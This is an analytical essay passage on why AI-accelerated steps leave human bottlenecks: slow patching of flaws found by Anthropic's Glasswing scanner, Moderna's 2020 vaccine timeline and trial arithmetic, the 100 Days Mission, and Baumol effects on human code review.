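By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three explanations: most reports were recent, it had probably missed some patches because projects don't always announce security fixes, and maintainers were so overloaded that several had asked it to slow down.

Under the software industry's convention, which Anthropic follows, the finder keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 90 days ran out in August for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22. If all 629 patches released by November went to those flaws, 967 of them would still have been open after more than five months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Anthropic has withdrawn a total of 419 findings. Even if all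 of those were among the May reports, nearly half of the remaining May reports would still have been open.

Anthropic uses Claude to look for unannounced fixes. Uncounted patches could explain the gap between reports and patches only if that search missed about 85 percent of all patches, which would bring the real patch rate up to the 21 reports a day.

The quality of the reports is a more serious problem for this reading of the numbers. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers with no independent check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist and will never be patched. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner had reported in it. He confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no effect on security, three as not bugs, and one as wrong.

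Five out of 45 is 11 percent, and maintainers as a whole have patched 12 percent of the reports they received. If every project were like curl, they might be nearly finished patching.

There are good reasons to doubt that. Penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. Anthropic said 85 met its standard for reporting, 11 duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of what they reviewed, but Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone had already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because attackers can't normally reach that code. Curl also has a reputation for careful security work, so it may have had fewer serious flaws left to find.

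The ordinary bugs at curl still had to be fixed, and 11 were open when Stenberg wrote. The number of reports therefore fairly measures the work Glasswing has created, but it overstates the danger in the backlog.

Claude also overstates the severity of flaws. Garrity reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated by early September, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The outside firms were closer to Claude, and gave the same rating to 88 percent of the findings both had rated. They disagreed most about critical flaws, and accepted only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings.

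A growing queue does less harm if people deal with the worst items first, and maintainers seem to do so. By May 22 they had patched 14 percent of the reports rated high or critical and only 2 percent of the rest. But about a third of all reports were rated high or critical. If that share held for the whole period, seven such reports arrived each day, more than twice the daily number of patches for reports of any severity.

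Attackers have so far used very few of the flaws. Of roughly 95,000 that received a public identifier in 2026, only about 200 are on the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited, according to the November 13 edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). In an August interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity discussed data showing that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing from year to year. These figures are reassuring about the past, but they are weaker evidence about next year, when attackers may have models as good as Mythos Preview.

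#### Do the published numbers add up?

VulnCheck has audited the program several times and found that Anthropic's records are inconsistent. Besides the dashboard, Anthropic publishes a ledger with one entry per finding. In June, VulnCheck counted 27 fixed flaws in the ledger, while Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories. In September, Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. By November, the ledger listed 217 and the dashboard 629.

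Delayed disclosure may explain part of the difference. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details in the ledger only when the disclosure window closes, often 45 days after the patch. If it also waits until then to mark the flaw as fixed, the ledger would be missing about 45 days of patches. At 3.2 patches a day, that is about 145 patches, only about a third of the gap. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in bulk.

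He concludes from his audits that maintainers have fixed very little and that many of the findings were never worth much. If the ledger is right and the dashboard overstates the fixes, repair is even slower than three patches a day. But the bottleneck is looser if many findings are duplicates or trivial, because maintainers then have less real work waiting. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries in November, 1,654 were duplicates.

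The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote on June 8, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models.

The ledger partly addresses the complaint about trust. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of a finding, so when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they haven't changed. But a fingerprint can't show that a flaw is real or serious. Maintainers like Stenberg can judge that, and he is one of the few who have published a full tally.

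### Organizations that repair their own code

Anthropic's progress report also covers Claude Security, a product companies use to scan their own code and get suggested fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is 100 a day, about 30 times the rate for the open-source projects.

Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The 281 open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard had fixed a total of 97 by May 22. Microsoft's security fixes rose from an average of about 100 a month in 2025 to more than 1,400 in October 2026 and nearly 1,100 in November, according to Hackaday, which cites the journalist Brian Krebs.

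These figures show how much an organization can repair, but not whether it is keeping up with the flaws being found. Microsoft doesn't appear to publish how many flaws it has found but not fixed. Anthropic doesn't say how many companies used Claude Security or how serious their flaws were. Companies that sign up for such a tool in its first weeks probably have staff ready to act on the results.

Even so, the contrast is large, and the difficulty of the repairs doesn't easily explain it. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to who does the work, since companies fix their own code while open-source fixes usually need volunteers who go through the disclosure process. The openness of the code isn't the obstacle, because Firefox is also open source.

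The disclosure process slows down fixes because an outside firm has to reproduce the flaw, check whether someone has already fixed it, and write a report detailed enough to persuade a maintainer who has seen many worthless ones. A company's own engineers can skip most of these steps. The 90-day rule doesn't delay fixes, since a maintainer can release a patch on the first day.

Volunteer maintainers are a tighter limit, because they have other jobs and nobody can order them to work faster. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes both maintainers and companies as close to capacity, and cites curl, where security reports have doubled in a year. Anthropic recommends OSS Scanner only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports, so the projects with the longest queues are the least likely to benefit from it.

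Money could remove much of this limit. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably excludes flaws still in the queue. If each of the 18 extra patches needed every day took one engineer two full weeks, about 250 engineers would be enough to stop the queue growing. At a hypothetical $200,000 a year each, they would cost $50 million a year. Fewer might be enough, since an engineer can work on one patch while waiting for comments on another. More might be needed if newcomers have to learn the code first, and existing maintainers would still need to check the newcomers' work before accepting it.

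AI can also do some of the repair. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners use the model to write patches. Anthropic also promises to shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting the fixes into use. Better reports help too. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the internet relies on, told Help Net Security that engineers can quickly verify a report that includes a working attack. About 18 months earlier, he had found AI reports "appalling". At curl, though, most of the patches that came with the reports needed further human work.

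The steps up to the release of a patch are slow because few people do them and those people don't work for whoever found the flaw. Unlike the wait for immunity in a vaccine trial, none of these steps has a fixed natural duration, so the patching rate of 2026 needn't be permanent.

### From a released patch to an installed one

A finished fix can still wait, because projects often hold fixes for the next scheduled release. Curl had fixes for 22 vulnerabilities pending when it moved a release forward by a few weeks, to October 14. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explains that a report of one significant flaw prompted the change, and the other 21 fixes went out early with it. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, decided to release more often after seeing other researchers independently find the same bugs that AI tools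 had found. A flaw may therefore not stay secret while its fix waits.

More frequent releases mean more work for users. Microsoft can put a thousand fixes into one monthly release, which an administrator has to test and install only once. If every project released each fix as soon as it was ready, fixes would be available sooner, but administrators would have many more updates to install and might postpone more of them.

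Organizations between the developer and the user add another delay. An Anthropic researcher reported a flaw in the Linux kernel that let an attacker take control of certain servers over the internet without logging in. The kernel's developers released a fix in mid-October that changed four lines of code. Hackaday noted that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for their own users, still listed their versions as vulnerable on October 31. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, though not all were necessarily open to attack.

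Fixes to WolfSSL go through more steps before they reach users, because the library is built into other companies' products. Each manufacturer has to include the repaired version in its own update, and the device's owner then has to install it.

The wait is more dangerous once a patch is public, because attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic's security team used Mythos Preview to turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council.

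Governments can make their own agencies patch faster. On November 9, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to repair an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were already using. Patching quickly is harder for hospitals and factories. A hospital can't restart a patient-monitoring system whenever a patch appears, and a power plant operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown before updating the computers that run the machinery. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England about two months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used.

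Suppose a flaw in a plant's control system takes one month to find and confirm, two weeks to patch, and two weeks to pass through the equipment maker. The patch then waits an average of six months for the plant's yearly shutdown, bringing the total to eight months. If AI makes the finding and the patching instant, the total falls to six and a half months. If the plant instead schedules two evenly spaced shutdowns a year, the total falls to five months without AI, though each shutdown reduces the plant's output.

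Operators who can't install a patch can sometimes block the attack in another way. For the Linux flaw, administrators could turn off the feature that exposed it, but they had to restart the affected services for this to work. The Linux distributors Red Hat and AlmaLinux also published firewall rules that discard the unusual network packets the attack depended on. Almost no legitimate traffic uses such packets, so the rules could protect a server until its patch arrived.

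## How much of the wait for a vaccine could AI remove?

Enough extra engineers could clear the backlog of software flaws, but extra staff help a vaccine developer less, because part of the work is waiting for trial participants' bodies to respond to the vaccine and for some participants to catch the disease. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good case for measuring this wait because Moderna and its government partners published the date of nearly every step.

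### The Moderna vaccine, date by date

The virus's genetic sequence became public on January 10, 2020. Moderna (2020) reported settling the vaccine's design on January 13 and finishing the first batch on February 7. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which developed the vaccine with Moderna, injected the first volunteer on March 16. The large trial began on July 27. An independent board shared the trial's first result on November 15, and the US drug regulator, the FDA, authorized emergency use on December 18.

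"Wide use" has no single date. Healio (2020) reported that Anthony Fauci, who led the government's infectious-disease institute, expected the effort to vaccinate virtually everyone to continue well into 2021. By April 19, 2021, every state had opened vaccination to all adults.

| Event | Day | Days since the previous event | Share of the 343 days to authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence published | 0 | | |
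| Design settled | 3 | 3 | 1% |
| First batch finished | 28 | 25 | 7% |
| First volunteer injected | 66 | 38 | 11% |
| Large trial starts | 199 | 133 | 39% |
| First result | 310 | 111 | 32% |
| Emergency authorization | 343 | 33 | 10% |
| All US adults eligible | 465 | 122 | |

Design took three of the 343 days, or 0.9 percent. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, the speedup under Amdahl's law would have been 343/340, or 1.009, and the FDA would have authorized the vaccine on December 15 instead of December 18.

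The longest step was the 133 days between the first injection and the start of the large Phase 3 trial. NIH's Phase 1 trial gave 45 healthy adults two injections, 28 days apart, at one of three dose levels. Phase 2 began on May 29. According to slides Moderna showed the government's vaccine advisers, the company needed three things before it could start Phase 3: safety and antibody data from after the second Phase 1 injection, a safety report from Phase 2, and evidence of protection in animals.

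Day 42 is two weeks after a volunteer's second injection, so waiting for the immune response took about 42 of the 133 days. The other 91 went to recruiting volunteers, analyzing their blood, making doses and planning the next trial. Some of that is cognitive work, so the 0.9 percent figure understates how much time AI could have saved in 2020.

### The research behind the three days

The design was quick because researchers had already worked out most of it. The virus uses its spike protein to enter cells. The protein changes shape as it does so, and a vaccine works better if it trains the immune system on the earlier shape. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* (Corbett, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers had learned to lock a similar protein of RSV, a common lung virus, into its early shape. They then found that changing two amino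 acids did the same for the spike of MERS, another coronavirus. An mRNA vaccine encoding the locked MERS spike protected mice against a lethal dose of the virus.

In January 2020, within 24 hours of the sequence's release, the team used a computer to make the same two changes at the matching positions of the new virus's spike protein. They ran no further experiments to confirm the choice.

Moderna had also practiced. Its COVID-19 vaccine was its tenth against an infectious disease to enter trials. Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that NIH and Moderna had agreed on a dry run with the new virus before its sequence was public. Moderna's previous record, for a Zika vaccine, was ten months.

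How much time AI could save therefore depends on whether the wait includes research done before the pandemic. Suppose the earlier coronavirus research took six years, and AI could have done both that research and the vaccine design instantly. The total would fall from 2,533 days to 340, a speedup of about 7.4. This estimate is far too generous, because the research consisted largely of experiments on proteins and mice, but it shows that there was much more work to speed up before the pandemic than during it.

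For a virus without such groundwork, design could take up most of the wait, and AI that solved the design problem might save years. Researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, and much of the difficulty is that nobody knows what to put in it. AI would save time most reliably if researchers used it before an outbreak. Corbett and colleagues count 24 virus families, besides coronaviruses, that infect people, and think sustained study of them would allow a quicker response than the one in 2020.

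### Why an efficacy trial takes months

Antibodies in the blood don't prove that a vaccine prevents disease, so investigators have to wait until volunteers fall ill. In Moderna's trial, half of the 30,000 volunteers got the vaccine and half got salt water, and neither they nor the investigators knew who had got which. NIAID's *Promising Interim Results from Clinical Trial of NIH-Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that at the first count, 95 volunteers had developed Covid-19 symptoms, 90 in the salt-water group and 5 in the vaccine group. The vaccine's efficacy, the share of cases it prevented, was 94.5 percent.

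A few cases prove little, because with only five, a useless vaccine has a 19 percent chance of a 4-to-1 split or better in its favor. Planners therefore decide in advance how many cases they need, and the trial runs until it has them. Moderna planned its final analysis for 151 cases.

Let D be the number of cases needed and N the number of participants, half of whom get the vaccine. Let λ be the rate at which unvaccinated people fall ill per year and E the vaccine's efficacy. The unvaccinated half produces λ × N/2 cases a year, and the vaccinated half produces (1 − E) times as many. Adding the two and dividing D by the sum gives the time T, in years, that it takes to collect the cases:

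T = D / (λ × N × (1 − E/2))

A trial with 30,000 participants, a vaccine efficacy of 94 percent and a λ of 6 percent a year would collect 30,000 × 0.06 × 0.53 = 954 cases a year, or 2.6 a day, and reach 151 cases after 58 days. That λ is close to the 5.7 percent recorded in the placebo group of Moderna's 2020 trial.

According to *From Bench to the Clinic*, a review of how the mRNA vaccines reached patients, the trial counted only illness that began at least 14 days after the second injection, or 42 days after the first. If all participants got their first injection on the same day, the trial would last 100 days.

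| Trial | Days spent collecting cases | Days from first injection to last case |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 participants, λ of 6% | 58 | 100 |
| 60,000 participants, λ of 6% | 29 | 71 |
| 60,000 participants, λ of 12% | 14 | 56 |
| 30,000 participants, λ of 0.6% | 578 | 620 |

More participants or a higher infection rate would shorten the time needed to accumulate cases, but neither would shorten the first 42 days. The FDA also wanted a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second injection, which ends around day 89. In this example, a trial with more than about 37,000 participants would accumulate enough cases before the follow-up ended, so enlarging it further would not bring the authorization forward.

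Better analysis can shorten the wait for cases. NIH's *Phase 3 clinical trial of investigational vaccine for COVID-19 begins* (2020) describes a plan to use epidemic models to find places with high or rising infection and give nearby sites priority for enrollment. If an AI forecast had led investigators to sites with twice the infection rate, the wait for cases would have been 29 days shorter. The overall wait would have been only 11 days shorter, because the safety follow-up still had to finish.

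The real trial was more complicated than the example. Recruitment lasted until October, according to Clinical Trials Arena, so many volunteers had little time to contribute cases before the first result. But infections rose over the winter. Over the whole comparison, to March 2021, the salt-water group fell ill at an average rate of 13.7 percent a year, more than double the earlier figure.

The bottom row of the table describes a disease that is rare, or that distancing has made rare. Measures that protect people from infection also make it take longer to show that a vaccine works.

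### Overlap, law and people

Overlapping the trials saved far more time in 2020 than designing the vaccine instantly could have. NIH planned to follow its first 45 volunteers for 12 months after their second injection. If Moderna had waited for that trial to end, at least 393 days would have passed between the first injection and the start of the large trial, instead of 133. The authorization would have come 260 days later, in September 2021. Moderna needed only the early results to start the large trial, so the follow-up continued while it ran.

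Production overlapped with testing from the start. According to Corbett and colleagues, Moderna began making clinical-grade vaccine within five days of the sequence's release, while animal tests were still under way. When the first volunteer was injected in March, the company was already making material for Phase 2.

Moderna later made doses for the public before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. This is called at-risk manufacturing, because the stock is worthless if the vaccine fails. BioWorld reported that Moderna expected to deliver about 20 million doses by the end of December, and CIDRAP's *FDA authorizes Moderna COVID vaccine for emergency use* mentions plans to ship 5.9 million in the week after authorization. Even the first small batch had taken six weeks to make, test and ship. If Moderna had waited for authorization on December 18 to start production, the public would have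 had no doses before the end of January.

Outside funders took on much of the risk. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, paid for the first batch. By July, the US government's contract with Moderna had reached $955 million, including money for the large trial, according to FDAnews' *Moderna Launches Phase 3 COVID-19 Vaccine Trial* (2020).

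The legal steps were short because Congress had created emergency procedures years earlier. Moderna requested authorization on November 30. The FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 0 in favor on December 17, with one abstention (Mezher, 2020, *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine*), and the FDA authorized the vaccine the next day, 18 days after the request. Full approval came on January 31, 2022, according to an update by POZ (2020), so emergency authorization brought the vaccine into use 409 days earlier. Another emergency law, the PREP Act, protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over the vaccine. Without it, they might have hesitated to sell a product after only a few months of testing.

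According to Scientific American's *Moderna COVID Vaccine Becomes Second to Get U.S. Authorization* (2020), early authorization also complicated the clinical trials, because volunteers who suspected they had received the salt-water placebo now had a reason to leave and get a real vaccine.

After authorization, the pace depended on supply and on people choosing to get vaccinated. Twenty million doses are enough for 10 million people, about 3 percent of Americans. Another 122 days passed before every adult could sign up.

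### What AI has shortened since 2020

AI has made design faster. In work published by a Stanford team in 2025, AI agents designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the Covid-19 virus, and two of them bound newer variants better in laboratory tests. This is valuable for pathogens whose weak points are hard to find, but for a virus like the one of 2020, it improves a design step that took only three days.

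AI also does some of the reading and planning that come before experiments. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two such systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, which finished in hours what takes a research team weeks or months. He argues that reading and planning rarely set the pace of biomedical research. Grants take 12 to 18 months, recruiting participants can take years, mice need months to breed, and ethics boards and lawyers add more months.

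His best example is Capable, a startup that says its laboratory can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the six parts of its system. To reach 24 hours, the company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby.

Blekhman's list describes ordinary research better than an emergency. In 2020, funding arrived within days or weeks, and tens of thousands of people volunteered within three months. The remaining wait was for immune responses to develop, infections to occur and safety follow-up to finish. The institutional part of his list doesn't include that wait, and reforming grant-making wouldn't shorten it.

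The FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help its staff read and summarize documents. Companies can use similar tools to draft applications. Moderna's authorization took 18 days from request to decision. The FDA's advisers needed some of those days to study the data and meet, so AI could have saved only part of that time.

The dates from 2020 give a rough upper limit on the speedup. If AI had removed the three days of design, the 91 days between trials that the immune system didn't need, and all 18 days of review, the wait for authorization would have fallen from 343 days to 231, a speedup of about 1.5. The real speedup would be lower, because the 91 days included recruiting people and making doses. For the longer wait until every American adult was eligible, the same savings give a speedup of 1.3.

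AI can shorten the wait for a vaccine only if vaccine developers use the tools. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, criticizes researchers for publishing software that promises to speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need it or whether it beats their existing tools. He wants randomized trials to measure how much AI helps experts in government, universities and industry who work on biological defense. Until someone runs them, estimates of the time AI saves in this field will rest mostly on claims by the software's developers.

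### Can anything replace the wait for infections?

In a human challenge trial, investigators deliberately infect vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. This makes λ in the formula very large. In the first such study of Covid-19, in Britain in 2021, 18 of 34 unvaccinated young adults became infected. At that rate, a trial with 50 vaccinated and 50 unvaccinated volunteers would produce about 26 infections in the unvaccinated group, and one or two in the vaccinated group if the vaccine prevented 94 percent of infections. With two weeks allowed for infections to appear, the trial would end about 56 days after the first injection instead of 100.

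Most of this gain disappears in a fast-moving pandemic. Fifty vaccinated people are too few to reveal a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, so thousands more still need the vaccine and two months of follow-up, which ends on day 89. The challenge trial would then bring authorization forward by only 11 days. Investigators also have to grow a suitable stock of the virus and find a safe dose. The British study infected its first volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had authorized several vaccines.

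The gain is much larger when infections are scarce. In the table's last row, waiting for cases takes 620 days, and a challenge trial would save more than 500 of them.

The bioethicist Nir Eyal and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed challenge trials for Covid-19 in March 2020. They argued that healthy young adults could agree to a risk that was small for them, especially if they were likely to catch the virus anyway, and that a faster vaccine would prevent many deaths. Critics answer that nobody can know the long-term effects of a new disease, that doctors may have no cure for a volunteer who becomes seriously ill, and that results in healthy young people may not apply to older people. These objections are stronger for deadlier pathogens, and few people would defend deliberately infecting volunteers with an ebolavirus that has no treatment.

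Investigators can use immune markers to infer how well a vaccine works without infecting anyone. If they know what level of antibodies protects people, they can vaccinate a few hundred volunteers and measure their antibodies some weeks later. *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies* describes how investigators took blood from participants in Moderna's trial on day 57 and related their antibody levels to later cases of Covid-19.

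The second vaccine against a virus is much easier to test than the first, because researchers can measure an antibody marker of protection instead of running another efficacy trial. When the omicron variant appeared, Moderna's updated vaccine took nine weeks from the change of strain to approval, according to CEPI. But the marker came from the first vaccine's efficacy trial. For a new virus, regulators would have to use a marker from a related virus and trust that the same antibodies protect against both. If those antibodies don't protect against the new virus, millions of people could receive a vaccine that doesn't work, and it might take months to notice.

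AI could make such borrowing safer if it learned to use immune data to predict protection across a virus family. It would need vaccine efficacy results for several viruses in that family, and for most families nobody has run the trials.

### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI promotes the 100 Days Mission, a target of having safe, effective and accessible vaccines, treatments and tests within 100 days of a pandemic threat appearing. Moderna's 2020 schedule could not realistically have met that target. The first injection came on day 66, and investigators counted cases only from 42 days after a volunteer's first dose, so counting could not have begun before day 108.

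The mission therefore moves much of the work to the years before an outbreak. Developers would have prototype vaccines for relatives of the new virus, so they could skip the search for the part of the virus that triggers immunity. Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, told Devex that "you just break the glass and start the clinical trial" once the doses are ready. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) adds that factories, quality systems, supply chains, laboratory networks and regulatory arrangements should already be in place.

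Even then, the remaining steps barely fit into 100 days. Suppose doses are ready on day 14 and 30,000 volunteers get their first injection that day. With two injections, a safety follow-up as long as the one in 2020 would end on day 103. With a single injection, investigators would start counting cases on day 28 and have 151 by day 86, which leaves 14 days for a review that took 18 in 2020. Corbett and colleagues found that one dose protected mice, and suggested considering a single dose in outbreaks. A faster schedule would require regulators to accept immune markers as evidence of protection, or safety data from earlier vaccines built the same way.

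An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested the mission in 2026. The cause was Bundibugyo, a rare relative of the Ebola virus with no approved vaccine, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the outbreak an international emergency on May 17. By day 100, no vaccine was close to authorization. Two candidates were in Phase 1, and CEPI and its partners were still writing the protocol for the next trial.

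Some steps were fast. Within three days of the declaration, CEPI activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and regulators that it had set up in advance. The Serum Institute of India made trial doses of one candidate within two weeks of getting the materials. Volunteers received that vaccine within 12 weeks and Moderna's within 13. An adenovirus vaccine, the same general type as the Serum Institute's, took twice as long to reach its first volunteer in the Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016.

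Moderna was nonetheless slower than in 2020, when its first injection came nine and a half weeks after the sequence was released, though the two counts may not start from equivalent events. Less earlier research existed on Bundibugyo. CEPI notes that nobody had substantial data on this virus with the fast vaccine technologies, and that laboratories still could not measure an immune response quickly. Without a quick measurement, developers also cannot use immune markers as a shortcut for now.

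Other delays had little to do with science. Laboratories had test methods and blood samples from survivors, but moving the samples across borders required agreements that nobody had negotiated beforehand. Facilities for animal tests were hard to book at first. CEPI also lists gaps in liability protection among the problems to solve before the vaccine can be rolled out after the trials. AI could draft a sample-sharing agreement in minutes, but governments and laboratories would still have to agree on who controls dangerous material.

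The quickest protection may come from Ervebo, an existing vaccine against the more common Zaire type of Ebola. Health authorities allocated 20,000 doses to a Phase 3 trial that will test whether it also works against Bundibugyo, and another 50,000 to frontline and health workers. Scientists are checking whether people who received Ebola vaccines have antibodies that recognize Bundibugyo. WHO's advisers still expect a vaccine made for Bundibugyo to work best.

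CEPI plans drills with its partners to find such gaps before the next emergency, but the money for preparation is shrinking. In January 2026, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which monitors the mission, warned in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* that readiness was declining, although it counted AI and mRNA technology among the areas of progress. It attributed disrupted vaccine pipelines partly to the closure of major US programs. African and international health agencies had asked for $518 million for the Bundibugyo response, of which $333 million had been paid out by late August. CEPI warned that without more money the next trials could start late.

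## Does cheap analysis make the remaining human work scarcer and dearer?

A step can become more expensive even if it takes no longer than before. If AI makes analysis and design nearly free, more defenses will reach the people who test, inspect and install them, and those people can ask for higher pay. But AI also frees analysts and designers, and if enough of them learn to do this work, pay will come back down.

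Suppose a country employs 60 engineers, who design flood barriers, and 40 inspectors, who check every barrier before it goes into use. Together they finish 100 barriers a year. Everyone earns the same, and the government has a fixed budget for their pay. AI then takes over the design work at almost no cost, and the government spends the whole budget on inspectors.

| Engineers who become inspectors | Inspectors | Barriers per year | Inspectors' pay compared with before |
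|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 100 | 2.5 times |
| 6 | 46 | 115 | 2.2 times |
| 30 | 70 | 175 | 1.4 times |
| 60 | 100 | 250 | the same |

In the top row, AI adds no barriers and saves the government nothing, because the entire saving goes to the inspectors. In the bottom row, each barrier costs 60 percent less than before. How fast the country moves from the top row to the bottom depends on training and licensing. An engineer might qualify as an inspector within months, but an American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice.

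The higher pay also requires that the government want more barriers. If 100 a year were enough, the 40 inspectors could already check them all, and the government would have no reason to pay them more.

The Baumol effect doesn't need a shortage, so it would gradually raise inspectors' pay even in the bottom row.

Jones uses radiologists to show how scarcity can raise pay. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and Jones argues that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise its pay. He expects pay to fall where AI does every task, and gives Uber drivers as an example. Radiologists' higher pay fits his model, but an aging population that needs more scans could also have raised it.

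### Who checks the code that AI writes?

Software companies have the best recent data on what happens to the human steps in a process when AI speeds up another step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their number of accepted pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before accepting it.

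Pull requests per developer reached 2.09 times their early-2025 level in April 2026, ten months after the order. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled.

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
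| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Given a written comment by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7 times, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without a comment. Careful human review therefore grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and AI review or quick approvals covered most of the remaining pull requests.

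There is little sign that people moved into reviewing. Total volume rose 3.1 times and volume per developer 2.09 times, so the number of developers writing code must have grown about 1.5 times, the same as the number of reviewers. This is approximate because the two volume figures come from slightly different samples. Some people moved toward writing code instead, as managers who had written little before increased their output more than any other group.

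It is harder to tell whether the company lost anything. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of pull requests, and follow-up bug fixes by the same author didn't rise either. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that neither measure captures security incidents or code that becomes hard to maintain. If the missing reviews don't matter, human review was less essential than it seemed, and demand for reviewers will fall. Some companies already work on that assumption. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

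*Cost disease in defense and public administration* (Borge, Hove and colleagues, 2018) summarizes work in which William and Hilda Baumol suggested that theaters might respond to rising labor costs in a similar way, by cutting rehearsals or using simpler sets. Approving something without comment likewise takes less labor than reviewing it fully. The equivalent in defense would be an inspector who signs the form without opening the panel, and a count of completed inspections would not show the difference.

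AI also helped much less with the company's older code. Adopting the tools raised a developer's output by about 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones. Power plants and hospitals run a lot of old software, so defenders there may have less new code to review but also benefit less from the tools.

This is one company, which paid for unlimited AI tools and chose to automate review. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, have broader data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The combined effect of three generations of tools becomes smaller at each stage:

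| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

They also found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They estimate from the decline between stages that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25. At that elasticity, making AI infinitely productive at tasks that account for half of all costs would raise output by only 26 percent if nobody changed jobs.

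The human bottleneck is only inferred from the measured decline between stages. AI tools tend to write wordier code, which inflates the first row. People may also take up new tools when they are busy anyway. Developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, saved 23 percent more sets of changes. And if many of the extra projects weren't worth publishing, releases would lag even with plenty of reviewers. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new apps went unused because they were poor or because users need time to find them.

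Neither study measured pay. They show that human checking can fall behind when AI speeds up production, as it did for the overloaded volunteers who maintain open-source software, but they don't show that checking became more expensive. Employers may have asked for more work at the same salary or accepted less checking. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that the ability to evaluate AI's code is concentrated among experienced developers, and that relying on AI can erode it. If so, the people AI frees from writing code may not be ready to check it.

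### The Baumol effect over decades

In *Baumol's Diseases*, the economist William Nordhaus examined industry data from 1948 to 2001. Industries whose technology improved slowly had rising relative prices, as Baumol predicted. Their output also shrank relative to the rest of the economy, so buyers changed the proportions of what they bought.

That is a problem for defense if governments, like other buyers, buy less when prices rise. Borge and colleagues note that most studies find governments keep buying public services when the price rises. But in Norway between 1880 and 1990, demand fell enough to offset the effect of rising prices on public spending. A country could therefore keep its defense budget steady and end up with less protection.

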